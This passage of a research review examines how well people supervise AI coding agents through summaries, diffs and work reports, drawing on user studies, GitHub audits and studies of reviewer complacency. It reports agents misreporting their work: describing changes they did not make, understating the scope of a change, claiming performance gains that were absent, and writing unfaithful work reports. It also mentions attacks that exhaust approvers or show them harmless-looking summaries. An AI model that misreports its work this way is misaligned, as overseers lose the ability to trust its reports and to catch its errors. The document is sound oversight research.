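With 48 judgments per interface, the accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgments with the ordinary interface and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the checklist did not increase the number of errors they caught. The difference comes entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary interface.

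The average saving of 12 seconds is about 5% of the review time, far less than the cost model predicts for a long run. The model assumes that the reviewer reads a summary instead of the trace, but these participants had both. They could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which the researchers think may have evened out accuracy between the two interfaces. The five-minute limit may also have reduced the difference in time.

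The change in confidence is more worrying. Participants were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one with the ordinary interface, but 0.1 points less confident with the new one. Choosing the answers reviewers felt least sure about for a second review would therefore have helped catch some errors with the ordinary interface, but would have been useless with the new one.

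Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may be partly responsible, because they are easy to see and some were wrong. One participant said the interface seemed "100% confident". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes the result as an improvement in confidence more than in accuracy, but greater confidence in wrong answers is not an improvement.

### How certain these results are

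The researchers report effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. This puts seconds and confidence points on a common scale. For example, confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose by 1.18 points. Dividing that by the typical spread of about 1.35 gives an effect size of 0.87, or 0.85 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

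Each effect size has a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people's judgments moderately worse or much better. The effect on time was −0.29 (negative means faster), with an interval from −1.95 to 1.26, so the true effect could be a large saving or a large delay. Even the 41 seconds saved when participants rejected a wrong answer has an interval that includes zero.

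The interval for confidence in wrongly accepted answers runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 22 judgments as independent although only 12 people made them. Reviewers' overconfidence is a risk worth testing in a larger study, but its size is very uncertain.

All the participants knew they were there to judge the agent's answers, and most of the questions had a single right answer. At work, people may check less carefully and may disagree about what counts as correct. For example, several participants in the aquarium task noticed that prices varied by day and wanted to deal with this in different ways.

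### Longer runs

None of the Magentic-UI studies varied run length, so they cannot show whether a summary keeps review time from growing as runs get longer. The interviews by Suh and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. One researcher's runs typically lasted 5 to 30 minutes, and making sense of the results took 30 minutes to an hour. Two others had runs lasting from four or five hours to more than 19, and reported spending "2+" hours on the results.

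Review time therefore seems to grow much more slowly than the length of the run, even without a special summary format. But these are estimates by different people doing different research, and "2+" hours has no upper limit. The researchers with the longest runs may also be leaving more of the output unread. All 12 people interviewed said they often or always felt overwhelmed by the volume of output.

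Suh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent investigated questions chosen by 14 researchers. The runs averaged 84 minutes and produced about 170 items each, mostly papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings. Each participant reviewed one run in an ordinary chat workspace and another in Atlas, which displays the run as a tree. Each point on the tree has a card summarizing what the agent did and why, and the branches include options the agent postponed or ruled out.

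Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the chat workspace. Their median workload rating was 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat workspace. The chat log also contained the rejected options, but participants had trouble finding them there. Eight participants used the options in Atlas as a list of ideas to return to.

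Participants had 20 minutes for each review, so the experiment could not show that Atlas saves time. They could also ask the agent for summaries in both conditions. The results are participants' ratings of their own understanding. The confidence scores in the Magentic-UI study are a reason not to treat such ratings as proof that people would catch more errors.

### Other experiments on reading agent traces

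No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured human review time with and without an agent-written summary. The closest experiment is in *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026), which tests a tool of the same name for debugging coding agents. A language model condenses each message between the agent's program, its model and its tools into one sentence, and the user can open the full message. Twelve participants used either AgentStepper or raw logs.

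Participants using AgentStepper scored 67% on understanding what an agent had done, compared with 64% for those using raw logs. They found bugs in the software that runs the agent 60% of the time, compared with 17%. These gains may not come from the summaries, because the tool also lets users pause an agent, step through its actions and see its code changes as they happen. Looking for bugs in that software is also a different task from reviewing an agent's work. And because AgentStepper writes a sentence for every message, longer runs still produce longer summaries.

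In two experiments, reorganizing a trace saved people a lot of time without the agent having to write an account of its work. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people what an agent had done, how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. With the new display, participants took 90 seconds per question and were 93% accurate, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with a standard dashboard. One very low score with the dashboard contributed to the difference in accuracy.

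In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws an agent's actions as a diagram and marks failed ones in red. Twenty participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where errors had occurred and what had caused them. They took 44 seconds per question and answered 95% correctly with the diagram, compared with 100 seconds and 76% with the original logs.

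These savings are far larger than the 5% in the Magentic-UI study, probably because the questions were about what was in the trace. A program can mark a failed command in red, but not a ticket price that the agent guessed. Better navigation helps people who know what they are looking for, but in an ordinary review, the reviewer may not know that there is an error.

Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users before designing VibeTrace. The users questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found that reviewers worked faster when given automatically selected evidence from a web agent's run, but were not significantly more accurate.

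There is even less evidence on diffs and progress notes. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers a visual diff that maps how an agent has changed a program's structure. During a week of ordinary work, it helped them see whether changes stayed within the intended scope, but the study had no comparison group. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) estimates how much searching a handover report would save the person taking over a task. It scores the reports against the task's known state and does not observe anyone using them.

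Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, plan a more direct test. They will give reviewers of real pull requests by agents either the diff alone, the raw trajectory, or a short summary in which every item links to the steps behind it. They will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, but also review time and whether reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy. This would address the most important gaps in the Magentic-UI studies, especially if the pull requests came from runs of very different lengths. However, a program will extract these summaries from the record. To test the summaries that reviewers usually get, the experiment would need another group that receives the diff with the agent's own description.

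## Experiments on whether people keep checking

In the cost model, the reviewer checks five claims in every report. In practice, people may stop checking once the work looks finished, or once the agent has been right many times in a row. Several experiments test this, but most cover a single session and measure how people treat an agent's output in general, not its summaries.

### Code that passes its tests

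In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without looking closely. Some had done so on purpose because the task was unimportant or time was short. One had checked the work at first, then decided after good results to "let it do it". Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

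In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read, edit and run the code, question the agent, and run automated checks that the code had to pass before they could submit it. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and two had a silent defect that broke a requirement without making the checks fail.

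Participants readily spotted the obvious defects but found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for failures as for successes, so it was of little use for detecting mistakes, much as with the checklist interface in the Magentic-UI study.

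In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a canceled charge might not.

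| Outcome for the silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Found and fixed | 28 |
| Missed: ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Missed: made only generic checks | 23 |
| Missed: tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Missed: produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized but not fixed | 4 |

Extra checking led people to recognize the defect in only 32 of 65 cases, whereas the cost model assumed that a check always reveals a false claim. More than half of the failures came from generic checks, which would be the same for any task, such as asking the agent to check its code. Rerunning the tests after reading "all tests pass" is also a generic check. If the tests don't cover the error, the claim is true and the reviewer learns nothing new.

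Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed a defect. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. A team deciding which approvals need a second look could therefore ask reviewers whether they checked more or less carefully than usual.

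A single success may also have been enough to make participants in the experiment relax. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when they handled one correct solution in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had been wrong. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better and were more likely to understand the results. Practice, rather than the feedback, may explain some of the improvement.

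The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Four of the six solutions were wrong, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be of an agent that is usually right. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort.

### Whether reviewers understand the work

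A reviewer has to understand the work to choose a good check. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code an agent wrote for them. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic code examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

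Afterwards, the students took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code. They could not look at the code, apart from the excerpts in the questions. Averaged over the four types of question, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. The largest gap was on questions where students saw two pieces of code that did the same thing and had to pick the one from their own program. Chatbot users got 96% of these right and agent users 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

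A reviewer can judge code without remembering its exact wording, so the gap in recall overstates the problem. But agent users also scored lower on questions about what a piece of code was for, with 63% against the other group's 86%. The two groups were nearly equal only on questions about what would happen if the code changed.

Among agent users, the seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on understanding, compared with 62% for the six who at some point let edits through automatically by sending their next request. The students chose how to review, and those who went file by file had also scored higher on a web programming test before the task (71% against 60%). An analysis that adjusted for this still found lower understanding among students who relied more on automatic acceptance. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored lower on understanding than the average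 chatbot user.

Diffs and summaries therefore did not make up for the understanding students lost by having the agent write the code. The experiment cannot show whether they helped, because every agent user had them. It also did not measure whether students caught errors. The agent users produced more accurate websites in less time. When both groups later had to extend their programs with only the chatbot, the agent users, who had started from better code but understood it less, did about as well as the other group.

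### When AI adds to the reading

In one large workplace trial, people checked the extra work an AI gave them, and doing so slowed them down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that reads a reviewer's comment on a proposed code change and writes a patch, a small edit meant to resolve the comment, so that the person who proposed the change doesn't have to write it.

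In October and November 2024, Meta randomly assigned code reviews to have these patches or not. Showing the patches to reviewers increased the time changes spent in review by 5.5%. It also increased the time reviewers spent looking at the changes, by 6.7% according to the results table but 5.5% according to the text. Reviewers said they felt obliged to vet any patch before approving the change. Review took longer even when they viewed the patches without accepting or rejecting them.

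Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, and ran a second trial. Time in review was 0.4% longer than without the tool, a difference well within what chance could produce. Authors accepted about the same share of patches as before, so collapsing them for reviewers did not make the tool less useful to authors.

Although the trials tested patches rather than summaries, a long summary next to a full diff could have the same effect if reviewers feel responsible for both. Collapsing the details avoids this by making the check optional. Maddila and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers in the first trial caught bad patches that reviewers in the second trial missed, so we don't know whether making the check optional lets more bad patches through.

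### Automation complacency

Researchers studied this kind of supervision long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it is reliable. Endsley and Kiris (1995) described the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who no longer do the work lose track of what the system is doing and struggle to take over.

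Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make all of this worse. An agent produces more material than its user can follow and repeatedly asks for approval, while the user gets less practice at the underlying work. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a position paper, and the loop is a prediction, not an observation.

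A test of repeated approvals fits the prediction that attention fades. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved a coding agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

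Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check. Still, 13.6% is low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

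In ordinary use, according to the same article, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject a plan because they changed their minds rather than because they found a mistake. But the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones, which is a reason to give them one good summary rather than many approval requests.

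### Reviewers followed over months

People's behavior in an hour-long experiment may not predict their behavior over months of work. The closest long-term evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

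Yu and colleagues consider habit a better explanation than justified trust, because they think reviewers who had only learned to trust the agent would still inspect its code as closely. This argument is weak, since someone with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to inspect its work less. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so comments would fall even if reviewers read every line.

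Two other findings are stronger evidence. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests also did not get smaller. But Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved, which it may have, since the companies behind the agents released updates during those months. A statistical model linked the rise in approvals to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date, but reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

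Developers give mixed accounts of whether they keep checking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time and found that their work had shifted toward verification. One said they had done much more fact-checking six months earlier, but another was spending more time checking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of summaries. Pull requests come with descriptions, but Yu and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers relied on them. The nearest comparison may be in medicine, where AI tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to correct. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study in working clinics, found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes as drafted, though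 some of those may have needed no changes.

Reviewing drafts can work well. *For the record*, a review of research on tools that draft medical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. A doctor reviewing a note was at the consultation, whereas someone reviewing a long agent run usually did not watch it. No published study appears to have measured whether people who rely on agents' summaries check them less after several weeks.

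### When checking less makes sense

Checking less can be reasonable when an agent improves. The break-even rule from the cost model also applies to a single check. Suppose an agent is wrong 2% of the time, a check finds half of its errors, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The check then saves 6 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes 5. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, the check saves only 3 minutes and is no longer worthwhile.

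*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees also said they checked important work more carefully.

Experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than giving up on supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* covers an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions in the same study as small. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*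 (2026), Microsoft has proposed a similar approach, in which only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to a person.

The reviewer has to know the error rate, but their own experience is a poor guide to it. After twenty reviews in a row without a problem, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, an error rate above about 14% if they would have noticed every error. If they notice only 39% of errors, as with the silent defects, they can rule out only rates above about 35%. Each error they miss counts as a success and makes them trust the agent more.

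Past success is also a poor guide if errors are concentrated in work that nobody checks. The Singapore Consensus mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear out human approvers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Such attacks would easily get past a reviewer who had, with good reason, stopped checking summaries of routine work.

Reviewers are justified in relying on summaries if they base that reliance on an independently measured error rate, for example from auditing a random sample of runs in full, and if they go back to checking more when that rate or the stakes rise. An experiment could test this by making an agent less reliable partway through several weeks of work while keeping its summaries equally polished. Reviewers would start checking more if their trust was justified, but not if it was based on how the summaries looked.

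Mitchell and colleagues suggest that workplaces plant known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. They also suggest watching for review times that stay the same while the agents' work becomes more complex, as a sign that attention is fading. But summaries are supposed to keep review times constant, so a team that uses them cannot tell from review times alone whether its reviewers have become more efficient or have stopped checking. It would need the planted errors as well.

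## Audits of pull request descriptions against the code

The risk of trusting an agent's summary without checking it depends on how often such summaries are wrong. This is easiest to measure in pull requests, because each one contains both the agent's description and the diff. Most of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 closed pull requests from popular repositories. They flagged 406 of them, or 1.7%, as clear mismatches. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

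### How the score works

Nobody could read 23,247 diffs, so Gong and colleagues used a formula:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code that changed. File type measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, changed. Task type measures whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. The total score ranges from 0 to 1, and Gong and colleagues flagged everything below 0.61.

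The weights affect which mismatches the score can find. If a description mentions new tests but no test file changed, the file-type part can fall to 0, and the total is then at most 0.6, just low enough to flag. A description that is far too short for the change but passes the other two parts still gets at least 0.7, so an understated change is flagged only if the description has a second fault.

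The online shop's summary would probably pass easily, because it reads like the description of a bug fix and mentions tests, which the diff includes. No formula for comparing the summary with the diff could expose the false claim about the tests or the omitted table deletion.

### What the mismatches look like

Two annotators sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions into eight types, three of which cover 86% of the cases.

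The most common type, at 45.4%, is a description that claims changes the agent did not make, such as updated tests when no test file changed. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' attempts to speed up software, reports a less obvious case from a project called softmaple. The agent described splitting the code into chunks, but the diff contained no such change, and the program built from the new code was byte-for-byte identical to the old one.

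In 22.0% of cases, the description understates the scope of the change. The shop's agent would have understated the scope if it had changed the date code for the whole shop but described only the repair to the monthly report. A reviewer who reads the whole diff will notice the extra changes, but one who uses the description to decide how closely to read might miss them.

Another 18.8% contain placeholder text, such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it". This text gives reviewers no information, but it is unlikely to mislead them.

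Some of the claimed changes may also be plans that the agent never carried out. Copilot opens a draft pull request before it does the work. It accounts for 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and 74% of its mismatches were descriptions that claimed changes missing from the code. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty, which would expose the worst of these in seconds. Cursor's most common problem, at 52.8%, was understating the scope of the changes, which takes longer to spot.

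These percentages describe the mismatches the researchers examined, many of which came from pull requests the score had flagged. The score is better at detecting missing test files than understated changes, so understatement probably accounts for more than 22.0% of all mismatches.

### How many mismatches the score misses

To test the score, two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score flagged 54.8% of the clear mismatches (its recall), and 74.2% of its flags were correct (its precision). Those figures match 23 of 42 clear mismatches flagged, plus 8 false alarms.

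If recall and precision were the same across the whole dataset as in the labeled sample, the true rate of clear mismatches would be about 2.4%. However, 19 of the 569 requests that the score passed in the labeled sample were clear mismatches, and the same share of passed requests in the whole dataset would raise the total rate to 4.6%. The estimates differ because the researchers chose the 600 labeled requests to cover every agent, task type and range of scores, rather than at random. They also used labeled data to choose the threshold, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

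All these rates count partly aligned descriptions as aligned, so a description with nine true sentences and one false one could pass, even if the false one is about security. The 1.7% therefore can't be compared directly with the cost model's assumption that 10% of individual claims are false.

Gong and colleagues also tried an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This method flagged 60% of pull requests as mismatches. On the labeled sample, it found 33 of the 42 clear mismatches, but about eleven of every twelve flags were false alarms. As an estimate of the mismatch rate, 60% is therefore far too high, though 1.7% is probably too low.

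### Comparing agents' descriptions with people's

Two other studies from January 2026 used text similarity to compare agents with human developers. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) examined 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. Agents' descriptions averaged 0.12 and people's 0.10 on a 0-to-1 measure of vocabulary shared with the code changes. With CodeBERT, an embedding model trained on code, the average similarities were 0.94 and 0.93. By these measures, agents describe their changes at least as well as people do.

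Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents did slightly better than people at describing individual commits but slightly worse at summarizing whole pull requests. They had a model write a message for each commit from the code alone, then compared it with the original message. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. When they compared each pull request's description with its commit messages, agents scored 0.86 and people 0.88. They conclude that agents struggle to combine several commits into one coherent summary.

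This would be a problem for long runs, which leave more to combine. But the difference is small, and the similarity score compares descriptions only with commit messages, not with the code. If an agent puts the same false claim in the description and a commit message, its score goes up.

A pull request description can be very similar to the code and still contain false claims. "All tests pass" and "all 18 report tests pass" use nearly the same words about the same subject, so an embedding model will score them similarly, but in the shop example only the second is true. In a long description, one false sentence also has little effect on the overall score.

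Even the lowest CodeBERT score among the agents' descriptions was 0.72, so much of the 0.94 average may simply reflect that both texts are about software. Researchers could test this by scoring each description against the diff from a different pull request. If the mismatched pairs also scored around 0.9, the score would be a poor measure of accuracy.

Ratings from a language model can be misleading. Pham and Ghaleb had GPT-4o rate commit messages, and it gave agents' messages a median of 4 out of 10 and people's a median of 2. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, used a model to judge whether pull requests contained evidence that someone had tested the changes. It rated agents' requests better than people's, but the differences shrank by 34% to 60% after adjustment for size, included tests and links to the reported problem. Only one measure used a fixed rule that ignored the description,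 and the remaining difference on that measure could have been due to chance. Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model was partly responding to presentation. They could not establish how accurate it was because their two human raters barely agreed (a kappa of 0.15).

### Do bad descriptions slow down review?

Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged and 80.0% of the rest. Among merged pull requests, the flagged ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge and the others took 16.0. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request.

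| Agent | Share flagged | Accepted: not flagged | Accepted: flagged | Hours to merge: not flagged | Hours to merge: flagged (number merged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% | 59.4% | 3.4% | 70.2 | 24.0 (8) |
| Cursor | 4.5% | 73.3% | 67.7% | 23.1 | 28.9 (21) |
| Claude Code | 0.9% | 69.3% | 50.0% | 31.4 | 6.1 (1) |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% | 87.2% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 38.6 (77) |
| Devin | 0.4% | 58.3% | 45.5% | 21.8 | 14.4 (5) |

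Excluding Copilot's pull requests shrinks the gap in acceptance from 52 points to 20, with developers accepting 62% of flagged requests and 82% of the others. Gong and colleagues still found a link between flagging and lower acceptance after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But they didn't adjust for whether the code worked or whether the agent had finished. An agent that stops halfway leaves both a bad description and unfinished code, and rewriting the description wouldn't get that code merged.

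Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes by agents, using data up to October 2025, and found that acceptance depended more on the repository than on the description. Developers accepted 33% of fixes in repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier pull requests by agents, and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. Rejected fixes had longer descriptions than merged ones, with a median of 271 words against 97, but the difference disappeared when they compared fixes by the same agent. Copilot writes longer descriptions than Codex, and developers reject its work more often.

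Qi and colleagues also had a Claude model compare 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model judged that the rejected fix's description overclaimed in 14 pairs and the merged fix's in 7. The accuracy of a description may therefore affect whether a fix is merged, but the model could also see the code and may have judged descriptions more harshly when the fixes were weaker.

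Other evidence suggests good explanations have a limited effect. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that commit messages explaining both what changed and why did not consistently raise acceptance or shorten review. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving an AI's pull request. These answers were self-reported, so respondents may have overstated how much they think for themselves.

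### Hours to merge are not hours of work

The evidence for a gap in merge time is weaker than the evidence for a gap in acceptance. Flagged pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Claude Code merged faster than unflagged ones, but there were only 14 of them in total. Cursor's flagged requests took slightly longer. Only Codex had a large gap in the expected direction, based on a reasonable number of cases.

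A few very slow requests also inflate the 55.8-hour average for flagged requests. The table's breakdown covers 112 of the 115 flagged requests that developers merged, and these took about 34 hours on average. The other three must have averaged about 850 hours, or five weeks. In the same breakdown, requests that weren't flagged took about 13 hours on average, so leaving out the slowest cases cuts the gap between flagged and unflagged requests roughly in half.

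More importantly, the time from opening a pull request to merging it includes nights, weekends and days when nobody looks at it. Flagged requests averaged 0.42 reviews and 0.37 comments each, compared with 0.74 and 0.64 for the others, so there is no sign that reviewers spent an extra 40 hours, or any extra time, on them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review.

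A quick merge can mean that nobody checked the change. Qi and colleagues found 306 performance fixes that the person running the agent had merged themselves. Of these, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those had no human comments. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it. But the code never set the field it used to check for stored data, so it kept recalculating.

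A long wait can be equally uninformative. Devin closed 37 of the rejected fixes itself, typically after almost nine days, with an automatic message about inactivity. No human had commented on 26 of those. Wait times on public repositories are also weak evidence of the review load inside companies.

### Structured descriptions and faster responses

Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared 33,596 pull requests by the same five agents. They linked descriptions with more headings and lists to faster reviewer responses and faster completion. They add that simpler changes or better code may explain the link.

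Their comparison is between agents, so it depends heavily on Codex, the only one that often used headings and lists. Codex also made smaller changes. Its pull requests closed after a median of 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, compared with 13 hours for Copilot. A minute is too short for much review, however clear the headings are. Qi and colleagues explain that the person running Codex usually opens the pull request from their own account and merges it, while Copilot's requests need someone else to merge them.

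Watanabe and colleagues also counted headings per 1,000 characters, which gives shorter descriptions a higher score for the same number of headings. In the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, Codex's descriptions had a median of 39 words. Two headings in a text of that length come to about 8 per 1,000 characters. One Copilot description in the same study had seven headings in 477 words, or only about 2 per 1,000 characters. The apparent benefit of structure could therefore come from brevity, or from having a small change to describe. Researchers could separate these effects by showing reviewers the same pull request with different layouts, assigned at random.

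### Newer agents and larger changes

Gong and colleagues used a subset of AIDev with pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's agents are much more capable. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that the way agents validated their work changed substantially even within a single collection period.

No newer study appears to have repeated the audit by Gong and colleagues. But two studies from autumn 2026 ran the code rather than relying on the diff alone, and they found problems far more often than 1.7% of the time.

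Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged performance fixes and compared each with the version before it. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did in a way the description didn't mention. Ten of these failed or gave a different result on inputs the code was meant to handle. In one, once more than 1,024 clients were active, a rate limiter let through a client it should have blocked for sending too many requests. The lines responsible were in the diff, but a reviewer would have had to work out their effect.

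In *Below the Stopwatch*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) tested 82 pull requests with claimed performance improvements, all from the latest release of AIDev. Of these, 32 made the program faster, 28 had no clear effect and 22 made it slower. A coding agent that hadn't seen the claims wrote the test workloads, so some may not have covered the conditions in which a change would help.

Sehgal and colleagues also checked whether the program got faster for the reason stated in the description. According to its description, one pull request for a photo application made the program load items only when needed. The program took 12% less time but read 2.5 times as much data as before. A reviewer who timed it would have confirmed the speedup and might have believed the wrong explanation.

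Neither study gives a general error rate. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to build and run, and claims about speed are harder to get right than claims about which files changed. A reviewer can quickly see from the diff whether an agent added a test, but someone has to run the program to find out whether it is faster. Work reports contain more of these harder claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that they also describe which commands ran and which version a test checked. Audits of such reports have found much higher error rates.

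None of these studies shows whether descriptions get worse as changes get larger. Gong and colleagues only adjusted for size in their analysis. Agents' pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's data were typically small, with medians of 90 changed lines, three files and one commit. Large changes are also harder to audit with these methods. Ogenrwot and Businge warn that GitHub may cut off very large diffs, and Dautovi and Wu gave their model at most 120,000 characters of changes, which they call the main threat to their results on size. An audit of long runs would need the complete diffs and the number of steps behind each pull request. Researchers could count the steps from session logs where available.

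## Audits of agents' work reports against the record of the run

A diff cannot confirm many of the claims in an agent's final work report, such as that the tests passed or that a fix is live. Checking them requires comparing the report with the trajectory. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, researchers from Peking University and Microsoft did this for 435 reports from real coding sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57 (13%).

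### How the researchers chose and judged the reports

The reports come from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers agreed to share from their sessions with command-line coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,785 of these sessions from January to April 2026. Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses labeled with a model, so the 37% mostly describes Claude models from early 2026.

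The Peking University and Microsoft team drew 500 sessions at random and looked for one complete report in each. It excluded 33 sessions that had no suitable report, 16 reports that were not about work on a task, and 16 that it could not classify, which left 435 reports.

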